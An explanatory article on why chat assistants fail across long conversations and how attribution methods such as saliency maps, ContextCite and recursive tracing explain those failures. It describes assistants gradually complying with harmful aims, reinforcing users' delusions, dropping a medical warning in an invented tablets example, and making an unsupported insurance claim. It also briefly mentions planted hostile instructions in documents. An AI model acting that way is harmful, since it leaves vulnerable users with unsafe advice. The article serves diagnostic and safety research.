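# Explaining Model Failures in Multi-Turn Dialogue

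## Failures that build up over a conversation

A large language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT uses a model like this to continue a conversation. People mostly judge an assistant's failures one message at a time, such as a wrong answer, an invented reference, or a reply it should have withheld. But in some failures, each message looks acceptable next to the one before it, yet the conversation ends somewhere it should never have gone. An explanation of such a failure has to cover how the conversation developed as well as its last message.

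The reason lies in how chat software works. When a user sends a first message, the software passes it to the model, usually behind some standing instructions, and the model writes a reply. When the user sends a second message, the software passes along the whole transcript: the first message, the model's own first reply, and the new message. The model continues from there. Write U1, U2 and so on for the user's messages and A1, A2 and so on for the assistant's replies. The model then draws each reply from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it:

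A_t ~ p( · | U1, A1, U2, A2, …, U_t)

Every A on the right-hand side is text the model wrote, so a mistake in A1 becomes part of the input for A2. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that reasoning errors, made-up facts and quirks of style passed from one reply to the next in this way, an effect it calls "context pollution". How much the earlier replies matter varies widely between conversations. About 36 percent of user messages were self-contained, and replacing all the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of the next reply about the same.

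A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user, the assistant or a tool the assistant calls, such as a search engine. The trajectory is the full sequence of turns. The failure turn is the first assistant turn that shows the unwanted behaviour, and the escalation path is the series of steps, by user and assistant, that leads to it from an acceptable exchange. The failure turn may not be the step that did most to cause the failure, a lesson that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) draw in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* from earlier work on failed runs of AI agents.

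### Four kinds of failure

Lost reliability is the clearest example. Suppose a user asks for a database query and gives the requirements one at a time. The model guesses the missing requirements in its first reply, then patches those guesses in later replies when it should discard them.

In gradual compliance, a user pursues a harmful aim in small steps. Someone who wants to frighten a former partner might first ask for help with an honest letter about hurt feelings, then repeatedly ask for a firmer tone. A model that would refuse the last version as an opening request may write it as the next revision. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi) reports that a model can settle into an unsafe stance early and defend it for the rest of a dialogue while its refusal rate at the final turn looks normal, so the end of such a conversation can be a poor guide to what came before.

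Persona drift is a change in the character the model presents. After an hour of friendly talk, a homework tutor told to give only hints may sound like a confidant and hand over the answers. SAN's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, a news report, describes conversations that become stuck in odd viewpoints or personalities. It attributes much of this to "context rot", the tendency of models to use information less well as more of it accumulates. This explanation is based on the conversation's length. Competing explanations attribute the drift to the conversation's path, meaning the particular replies along the way, and both may be true of the same conversation.

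The last kind is mutual reinforcement of a false belief. The user suggests an idea, the model responds with interest, the user becomes more certain, and the model's next reply starts from that certainty. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a public statement by OpenAI, gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model may miss the danger and strengthen the belief by exploring it with curiosity. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had conceded that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

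These kinds of failure overlap, but they differ in who drives them. In lost reliability, the user wants nothing improper, and the model goes wrong by relying on its own guesses. In gradual compliance, the user steers the model toward something improper. A false belief can grow without either party intending it, as each takes the other's last message as support.

### A task revealed piece by piece

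Lost reliability is the best-measured failure, because tasks with a right answer are easy to score. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing test sets. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries and commands to other software, solve school arithmetic problems, caption tables, and summarize about twenty documents. They split each instruction into "shards" that each carry one piece of information, with the overall aim in the first.

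One of their arithmetic problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. When the problem is split across turns, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and gives the numbers later. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers just before receiving it will get three hours. The right answer is five hours because eight snowballs melt each hour, but by the time the model receives the melting rate, its answer of three hours is already in the transcript.

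A second language model played the user. It held all the pieces, released at most one per message, and chose whichever fitted the conversation best. The model under test got no hint that more information would follow. Each conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The researchers scored the model's best answer in each conversation, which favoured the piece-by-piece condition. For comparison, they also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. They ran every test ten times on each of fifteen models, collecting more than 200,000 conversations.

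Models given all the pieces at once as a bulleted list scored 95.1 percent as well as they did with the original instruction, so splitting it up lost little information. When they received the pieces one at a time, their scores fell by 39 percent on average. Models that did better with single messages were not protected from this drop. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8 percent of its single-message performance, while the much smaller and weaker Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5 percent. Length is unlikely to explain the drop, since most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens.

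An average can fall in two quite different ways, and the paper separates them. For each instruction it takes the scores of the ten runs and computes

- aptitude, A = the 90th-percentile score, a measure of how well the model does when things go well;
- unreliability, U = the 90th-percentile score minus the 10th-percentile score.

If a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60, it may now solve six of them every time and four never, which makes aptitude (A) 60 and unreliability (U) 0. Or it may solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, which keeps A at 90 but raises U to 90. The experiment's results were much closer to the second pattern. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, to a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the model's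 choice of words) to zero helped in single messages but left unreliability at around 30 points in conversation.

In the conference version of their paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted the code and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Later answers in a conversation also tended to grow longer than answers to a single message, as if the model kept adding to an old draft. The timing comparison only suggests that answering early lowers scores, because the models were not assigned to answer early or late, and instructions that lead a model to answer early may be harder in other ways.

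Another experiment helps narrow down the cause. In one variant, the simulated user restated every piece in a single message at the end of a piece-by-piece conversation and asked the model to try again. In another, the user repeated all earlier pieces at every step.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Piece by piece | Piece by piece, restated at the end | Piece by piece, restated at every step |
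|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

In the fourth column of scores, the last message contains all the information the task requires, and the model has also made its earlier attempts. If the preceding conversation did no harm, these scores should at least match those for the pieces given in one message. GPT-4o scores 14 points lower, and GPT-4o-mini 18. Something in the transcript therefore lowers the scores even when no information is missing. The experiment does not separate the effect of the models' own replies from that of the scattered user messages, because it leaves both in place.

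The simulated user is the obvious weakness of the design, because real people seldom give exactly one fact per message. In a follow-up with 31 instructions, however, the drop appeared as soon as the researchers split an instruction in two, though these instructions were unusually complex. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and expect real losses to be larger, since their simulated user never changes its request and always supplies every fact in the end. That seems plausible, but real users also notice mistakes and complain about them, which the simulated user rarely did. The experiment was also limited to English tasks with checkable answers.

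The fifteen models date from 2025 or before. The committee that gave the paper an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, considered their age and judged the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Newer results mostly support that judgment. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li and colleagues ran the piece-by-piece test on five models and scored only the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, and the open-weight Qwen3-14B lost the most, 0.224. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with the full instruction but not the smallest loss. Losses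 were large for database queries and software commands but slight for summaries.

Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning before each reply helps. In the 2025 experiment, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, switching reasoning on raised scores by 7 to 14 percentage points in all five model families that allow the switch. The gains were smallest on items that test whether a model can avoid acting too soon, the habit that Laban and colleagues suspect.

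The effect extends beyond their six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in questions that require combining several facts, and looking up documents did not remove it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses follow-up questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. That comparison is less controlled, because a patient's second question may be harder than the first.

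### OpenAI on safeguards in long conversations

Public evidence is thinner for safety failures, and an important part of it comes from a company describing its own product. In a statement on 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but may offer an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages over a long period. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the statement is good evidence that the problem exists. However, it doesn't include failure rates or identify which earlier messages weaken the safeguards.

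OpenAI has since reported progress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) claimed a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder relayed a further claim that the updated model was over 95 percent reliable even in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. A model that already passes a test 95 percent of the time cannot improve on it by 50 percent, so the May tests must have been harder or different. They were internal tests built around difficult cases, and the post gives no starting rates. Its description of the problem is more informative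 than its numbers. OpenAI writes that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something very different next to earlier signs of distress.

### Who asks for an explanation

Developers and auditors both need to know why a conversation failed. A developer wants to know what to change, and might use different training data, add a line to the system prompt, or add software that starts a new conversation when one goes wrong. An auditor, who checks the system from outside the team that built it, wants to know what happened and whether it will recur. If good and bad runs of the same task differ by 50 points, as in the unreliability figures above, an auditor who has seen one failure cannot yet tell whether it happens in half of all conversations or one in two thousand.

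The usual way to explain a model's output is attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. A saliency map displays these scores, typically by shading the tokens of the text. Any explanation can be judged on its faithfulness and its usefulness. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what drove the model's behaviour. Usefulness is how much it improves what a person does with it, such as finding or fixing a fault. A complete record of the model's internal arithmetic would be faithful but would help almost nobody. A neat but unfaithful story about one bad message may persuade a developer to fix the wrong thing.

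A similarly named line of research uses dialogue to explain a model's predictions, typically ones made from a table of patient or applicant data, whereas the failures described above occur in the dialogue itself. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who used attribution methods on models for diagnosis or loan approval. Nearly all of them wanted to ask the model follow-up questions about a prediction in conversation. Twenty-four disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was, a complaint that also applies to explanations of dialogue failures.

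### The tablets conversation

An invented conversation illustrates the difficulty. A user who takes tablets for high blood pressure reports feeling tired (U1), and the assistant advises seeing the doctor (A1). The user calls the doctor dismissive (U2), and the assistant agrees that doctors overlook this sort of thing (A2). The user then reports feeling better after skipping two doses (U3), and the assistant calls that a sign that the tablets are causing the tiredness (A3). When the user asks how people in general stop taking such tablets (U4), the assistant answers and includes a warning (A4). The user then asks for a plan (U5), and the assistant writes one without a warning (A5).

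Which turn counts as the failure turn depends on how the unwanted behaviour is defined. If it is helping a patient to stop prescribed medicine without a warning, the failure turn is A5, because stopping some blood-pressure medicines suddenly can be dangerous. An auditor concerned with unsupported medical conclusions would choose A3, because a tired person may feel better after two missed doses for many reasons unrelated to the tablets.

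The conversation partly resembles gradual compliance and partly resembles a false belief that two parties build up together, though the user means no harm. A2 restates a complaint about one doctor as a fact about doctors in general, which weakens the advice in A1. A3 supplies a reason to stop. A4 seems to recover by including the warning, but it also treats stopping as an ordinary topic. The model receives all of these turns as input when it responds to U5.

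A5 has several possible explanations. The word "plan" in U5 may have caused it by itself. The verdict in A3 may have made stopping look sensible, or the sympathy in A2 may have set a tone that every later reply kept up. Perhaps the model left out the warning because it had just given one in A4. A developer would need a different fix for each of these causes, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell which is right.

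## What saliency maps show on a transcript, and what they miss

A5 in the tablets conversation, the plan without a warning, still has four possible causes. A saliency map is the easiest way to look for evidence about them, because it needs only the recorded conversation and a copy of the model. It gives a number for every token the model read before writing A5.

### Scoring the tokens

An analyst first chooses the part of the output to explain, called the output span. A program then scores every token in the transcript for its effect on that span and adds up the scores within each turn to give a total for each turn (U1, A1 and so on).

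The usual measure of effect is how probable the model finds the span. If x is the transcript before the span and r_1 … r_m are the tokens of the span, the measure is

F(x) = (1/m) · [ log p(r_1 | x) + log p(r_2 | x, r_1) + … + log p(r_m | x, r_1 … r_(m−1)) ]

At this stage, the program feeds the recorded reply to the model token by token and saves the probability of each next token. The model generates no new text. If the span starts partway through a reply, the earlier part of that reply belongs to x.

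Gradient methods use the fact that a model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. Write e_i for the embedding of token i. The gradient ∇_i F measures how fast F changes when the numbers in e_i change slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

s_i = e_i · ∇_i F(e)

One backward pass gives this score for every token. It estimates how far F would fall if e_i shrank to zero, assuming that F keeps changing at the same rate. That assumption often fails. Once the model gives a word a probability near 1, small changes to the input barely alter that probability, so the token that raised it so high can score close to zero.

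Integrated gradients tries to correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline e′, often all zeros, to the real embeddings:

s_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i F(e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

In practice, a program samples a few dozen points on the line. Apart from sampling error, all the token scores add up to F(e) − F(e′), the difference in F between the real input and the baseline.

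Deletion-based methods remove parts of the input and record how the probability of the output changes. Leave-one-out removes each part separately, which takes one run of the model per part. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce that cost by removing random subsets. They divide the context into d sources, usually sentences, and describe each subset by a list v with v_i = 1 if source i stays and 0 if it goes. For a response R to a query Q they compute

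f(v) = p(R | the sources that stay, Q)

g(v) = log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]

and then fit a linear model to the results:

g(v) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_d v_d

The weights w_i are the scores. The second line converts probabilities to log-odds, which can take any real value and so suit a linear fit. Lasso regression fits the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

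The scores did well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested them on documents. The tests used questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the response more than removing those ranked highest by gradient, attention or text-similarity methods. When the researchers planted a hostile instruction in a document and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95 percent of the time.

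The same method works on a conversation if each turn counts as a source. With U5 kept as the query, the tablets conversation has eight turns to delete, which gives only 256 subsets, so an analyst could run the model on all of them.

### What attention weights add

In each attention layer, the model computes attention weights over the tokens it has read so far, which control how much information each token passes on. These weights require no extra computation, and they can look convincing on a dialogue. *Attentive History Selection for Conversational Question Answering* (2019) reports them turn by turn for a model that answers questions in sequence. When a question continued the current topic, the model put most weight on the turn just before it. When the topic changed, the model spread the weight fairly evenly, and when a question returned to an old topic, the weight moved back to the first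 turn.

However, an attention weight measures how much information flows from a token and is little guide to how that information affects the reply. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes this objection, and researchers still cite it when they question whether attention is faithful. Later results suggest that its faithfulness depends on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked sentences by attention averaged over the whole network, and this method performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. An analyst cannot know in advance how well it will work on a new model.

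One response is to multiply attention weights by gradients, so that a token scores highly only if the model attends to it and that attention affects the output. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for dialogues about medicine, finance and law, computing gradients for the last answer only.

### The tablets conversation under a map

All of these scores depend on which output span the analyst chooses, and the choice is awkward for A5. Suppose A5 opens with an offer to help and then sets out a schedule. If the analyst picks the schedule, the opening counts as part of the input. Since the opening already makes a schedule likely, the earlier turns may receive low scores. If the analyst picks the opening, U5 will probably dominate, because the user asked for a plan there. The fault in A5 is a missing warning, so neither span contains it and it has no tokens to score. The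 analyst can instead score a contrast, such as the log-probability of A5 as written minus that of a version with a warning. But someone has to write the warning, and a different wording may give a different map.

An early method for dialogue avoided this difficulty in a way that makes it unsuitable for explaining failures. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) scores every pair of an input segment and an output segment. In one version, the score is the average change in the output segment's log-probability when the input segment is added to a random selection of the other input segments. The paper applies the method to a human-written reply because errors accumulate in replies sampled from a model, but those errors are what we need to explain in a failure. Applied to the tablets conversation, the method would explain the probability the model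 assigned to a good answer it never gave.

Saliency scores also follow the topic of a reply more readily than its stance. A5 is about tablets and doses, so removing the turns that mention them would make its text much less probable under the model, simply because the topic would be missing from the context. U1 and U3 could therefore score highly regardless of what made the model drop its warning. A2, the remark that doctors overlook this sort of thing, may have done more to change the advice, but it shares almost no vocabulary with the plan. People reading the map may add to this bias, since "skipping two doses" looks more alarming than A2.

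Alarming words are a poor guide to how a conversation went wrong. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) tested a list of risky words and phrases on a benchmark of mostly synthetic conversations. At its most sensitive setting, the list flagged 59.3 percent of the unsafe conversations but also 50 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers then deleted the riskiest 15 percent of the user's words and had the assistant reply again. This made the last reply safe in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 49.5 percent when they deleted the same number of words at random. When a second model judged the replies, the figures were much closer, at 39.9 and 43.1 percent, but deleting the risky words still did no better. These results are for a word list, so they count against a saliency map only to the extent that it highlights the same words.

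Adding up scores causes a different problem when turns interact. Suppose A2 and A3 have no effect separately but together raise the log-odds of A5 by 4. In a second case, suppose either reply alone raises the log-odds by 4, and having both raises them no further. The table gives the true values and the best linear fit for each case.

| Replies left in the transcript | Both needed: true value | Both needed: linear fit | Either enough: true value | Either enough: linear fit |
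|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A3 only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The linear fit gives A2 and A3 a score of 2 each, whether both replies are needed to cause the failure or either is enough. So do Shapley values, a way of sharing credit from game theory that underlies the SHAP method. But a developer can prevent the failure by changing either reply when both are needed, and has to change both when either is enough. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, but they are misleading in another way. Each reply scores 4 when both are needed, which counts the same effect twice, and 0 when either is enough, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

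Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a fair answer to this objection. In their tests, linear fits predicted the effects of deletion well. In their main example, removing two key sentences together had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. That is plausible for an encyclopedia article, where sentences often supply separate facts. But the turns of a conversation respond to one another, so we have less reason to expect their effects to add up. Testing whether they do requires experiments that change several turns at once.

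The map of A5 also doesn't show the order of events. It gives nine totals, one for each earlier turn. If A3 has the largest total, the developer learns that the plan relied on the assistant's claim that the tablets were causing the tiredness, but not why the assistant made that claim. The reason is probably in U3, and perhaps in A2. This method, flat attribution, scores the whole transcript in one pass and doesn't measure what the earlier assistant turns depended on. U3 may even score low because its influence reached A5 through A3, which is still in the transcript.

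Chen and colleagues show how much an assistant's earlier turns can affect its later answers. In their benchmark, a model answers two to five connected questions, and an automated check compares its last answer with verified facts. Of 13 models, 12 had lower factual scores than when they answered the last question alone. To find out why, the researchers took 100 finance dialogues and replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones written by people. Qwen-2.5-7B then did better than it had on the last question alone. They also inserted different kinds of statements into the previous turn of 85 dialogues with GPT-4o. Errors relevant to the question did the most damage, and true but irrelevant statements did the least. These results are good evidence that the models' earlier mistakes cause much of the loss. The researchers had to change the history to get this evidence, because a saliency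 map of the last answer could at most have suggested which parts of the dialogue to test.

Finally, an auditor cannot learn from a score what would have happened otherwise. Even if deleting A2 makes the exact text of A5 a thousand times less probable, the model might still write a plan without a warning every time, in slightly different words. F measures the probability of one particular text, whereas the auditor is asking about a kind of behaviour. Deletion can also produce transcripts that would not normally occur. Without A3, for example, the user sends U3 and U4 in a row. The all-zero baseline of integrated gradients does not correspond to any conversation. To learn what the assistant would have done after a more cautious A3, someone has to write that turn and let the conversation continue from there.

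### General tests of attribution methods

Many of these doubts predate today's chat assistants. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues argued that a map is useful for debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned, which its weights encode. They replaced the weights with random numbers, either layer by layer until none of the original weights remained or in only one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A second test compared a normally trained model with one trained on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two of the methods tested, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, both used on image classifiers, gave maps that did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

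Later work narrowed that conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

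The randomisation tests are weak evidence against gradient times input and integrated gradients, because neither method modifies the gradients. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. A map of A5 could depend entirely on the trained weights and still highlight the topic of the reply when the developer needs to know what removed the warning.

A more serious objection to integrated gradients comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to know how a model f would behave if one feature of an example x, call it x_j, moved by up to some distance δ. The user has only the attribution scores Φ to go on. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

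- completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from the baseline;
- linearity, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously over a range extending more than δ on both sides of x_j, and that the baseline gives some probability to values in that range that are more than δ from x_j. The second is that the model class is rich enough to include any model that behaves in a chosen way within δ of x_j and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

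Take any two behaviours the user might want to tell apart, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between them from the scores alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity here are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about each kind of model. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

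In the simplest case, with one feature and one baseline point x′, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′). Two models can have the same values at x and x′ even if one is rising at x and the other is falling. Their scores are then identical, although the answers to the user's question are opposite. The plain gradient avoids this problem for small enough changes because it measures the slope at x directly.

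Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether trained networks behave this badly, using eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks per dataset and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, could do better on tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images. For such questions, the researchers recommend running the model many times on changed inputs.

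It is less clear how much of this applies to a transcript. The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, while A5 was written by one particular trained model. The theorem also requires features with more than a few possible values. When ContextCite is used on turns, each turn has only two values, present or deleted, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The theorem applies more directly to integrated gradients on embeddings, because those inputs are continuous and the method is complete and linear.

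*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. Its worked cases include boosted trees and random forests, so the result is at most suggestive for language models, but overlap is normal in conversation. For example, A2 largely repeats the complaint in U2, so the evidence may not support a ranking that puts one far above the other.

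### How well maps find the relevant turns

A saliency map that fails to explain a conversation can still help a developer find the right part of it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on conversations in which a user leads an assistant toward an unsafe reply. They counted a user turn as relevant if replacing it with neutral text and rerunning the conversation lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.25. They then computed saliency scores for the first unsafe reply, using the model that had written it, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-32B. Integrated gradients used 32 steps from an all-zero baseline. For comparison, they also ran a model trained to find relevant turns and passages.

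| Method | Average precision for turns | Relevant turn ranked first (%) | Separating relevant text from other text (50 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 83.1 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.0 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Purpose-trained model | 91.5 | 83.5 | 94.4 |

Average precision measures how near the top of the ranking the relevant turns come. Suppose a conversation has four user turns, two of them relevant, and a method ranks those two first and third. Going down the ranking, the share of turns so far that are relevant is 1/1 at the first relevant turn and 2/3 at the second. These average 0.83, or 83 on the table's scale. A random ranking of those four turns would average about 68, so 83.1 may be less impressive than it looks. The comparison gives no chance level for turns and covers only 86 conversations.

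Even so, gradient times input ranked a relevant turn first in about seven out of ten conversations. The method needs no training data and could save a developer a lot of reading in a long transcript. The purpose-trained model did better, but it had the advantage of learning from conversations labelled by the same procedure.

The maps did much worse in the last column, where the task was to separate the relevant text from the rest. Both gradient methods were barely better than chance. Shading on individual words is the most striking part of a saliency map, but in this test it carried almost no information. Subramanian and colleagues suggest this is because gradients measure the effect of very small changes, while the study's labels come from deleting text and generating new replies. The two can differ when an effect is spread over a passage or when the model is already nearly certain. Integrated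 gradients should handle near-certainty better, yet it ranked turns less well than the simpler method.

The benchmark also scores only the user's turns. This makes sense when the aim is to find what a user did to get an unsafe reply, but Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes cases in which earlier assistant replies contributed. In the tablets conversation, the same procedure might well rank U5 or U3 first, and either would be a reasonable place to start reading, but it could not rank A2 or A3.

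## Tracing a reply back through earlier turns

Suppose a saliency map of A5, the plan without a warning, points to A3, where the assistant blamed the tablets. The developer can then run the attribution method again to explain A3, using the five messages before it as the input. If the new map points to A2, the developer can repeat the step for A2. The result is a dependence graph, with arrows from each turn to the earlier turns it drew on.

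In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) automate this procedure and test it on conversations in which an assistant uses tools. They argue that a single pass makes a systematic error, which they call provenance collapse. Once an assistant turn has restated an earlier message, the model can write later replies from the restatement and attend little to the original. A single pass then gives the restatement a high score and the original a low one, even if everything in the restatement came from the original.

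### An insurance claim in turn 28

In the main example, an airline's assistant told a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund" (turn 28). The customer had given a user ID in turn 3, which started a series of lookups, and the tool result in turn 9 included a field about insurance. In turn 23 the customer gave a health reason for cancelling. In turn 24 the assistant combined the insurance information with the health reason and concluded that the customer was eligible.

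A single pass over turn 28 gives the highest score to turn 27, a tool result confirming the cancellation. Turn 27 doesn't mention insurance, so an auditor couldn't use it to confirm or reject the claim. The pass also misses turns 3 and 23. A recursive trace leads from turn 28 to turn 24, then to the customer's health reason and the insurance field, both of which the auditor needs to check.

### The recursive trace

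The trace starts from a span of text in one assistant turn and works backwards:

1. Split everything before the span into sentences, and score each sentence for its influence on the span. Any base attribution method will do, such as averaged attention weights or deletion.
2. Give each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, so that a long turn does not win just by containing many weakly relevant ones.
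3. Keep the three turns with the highest scores and draw an arrow to each.
4. If a turn is a user message or the system prompt, stop there, because its content came from outside the model. If it is an assistant turn, return to step 1 with the whole turn as the new span and only the text before it as context. If it is a tool result, draw an arrow to the assistant turn that called the tool and continue from that call.
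5. Stop after eight steps back. If the trace reaches a turn that is already in the graph, add an arrow to it without scoring it again.
6. Remove weak arrows. Write s(v, u) for the score of the arrow from turn v to turn u, and s* for the highest score among v's arrows. Keep the arrow only if s(v, u) ≥ 0.85 · s*.

Tool results need their own rule because the model did not write them and so has no attention weights for producing them. The last step uses a ratio because attention scores are small, typically 0.01 to 0.15, and vary across the graph. A fixed cut-off would remove too much in some places and too little in others.

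Suppose the first step in the tablets conversation scores A3 at 0.10, U5 at 0.09 and A2 at 0.06. The cut-off is 0.085, so the arrow from A5 to A2 disappears. The trace then scores the turns before A3, giving U3 0.12 and A2 0.11. The cut-off is now 0.102, so both arrows stay and A2 returns to the graph as a source of A3. A developer who read only the first set of scores would probably have ignored A2.

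The trace scores each turn at most once, and many branches soon end at a user message, so it avoids the thousands of scoring runs that three branches at each of eight steps could require. With averaged attention, a trace took about 0.6 seconds on the shorter conversations in the tests, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass.

Other methods also include indirect influence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, starts from a matrix W of direct scores between tokens. The entries of W² add up the influence that passes through one intermediate token, those of W³ through two, and so on. *TRACE* (2026) has a language model read the whole record once, along with the gap between what the user expected and what the agent produced, and name the cause without stepping through the graph. This costs a sixteenth as much as examining the turns one by one,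 but it depends on the agent naming its sources correctly in its written reasoning.

### How well the trace recovers sources

To test their method, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 spans from 685 conversations. ConFETTI, a test set with tasks such as booking hotels, banking and arranging medical appointments, supplied 109 of the conversations. The other 576 came from TauBench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Each span has a reference graph. The longest path from a span to a source averages 3.6 steps in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, and the longest path in the whole benchmark has 17 steps.

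Source recall is the share of the original sources in the reference graph that a method finds. Edge F1 compares the arrows. If P is the share of a method's arrows that are in the reference graph, and R is the share of the reference arrows that the method finds, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With averaged attention, source recall was 11 to 38 percent for a single pass, depending on the model and test set, and 82 to 94 percent for the recursive trace. The table gives averages over the four small open-weight models tested. Its middle column shows results for a single pass plus the rule that links a tool result to its call.

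| Measure (%) | Test set | Single pass | Single pass with tool rule | Recursive trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall | ConFETTI | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall | TauBench | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Edge F1 | ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Edge F1 | TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |

The middle column matters because the reference graphs follow the same tool rule, so any method that applies the rule will match some of their arrows automatically. The rule accounts for more than half of the improvement in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. It accounts for almost none of the improvement in source recall on TauBench, where the sources are further back in the dialogue.

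Source recall overstates how well the recursive trace works, because a method that visits more turns has more chances to include the right ones. On TauBench, the graphs contained about 18 turns on average, in conversations that averaged 27. Edge F1 is the fairer measure because it also penalizes wrong arrows. By that measure, the trace still does much better than a single pass but is far from reliable on long conversations.

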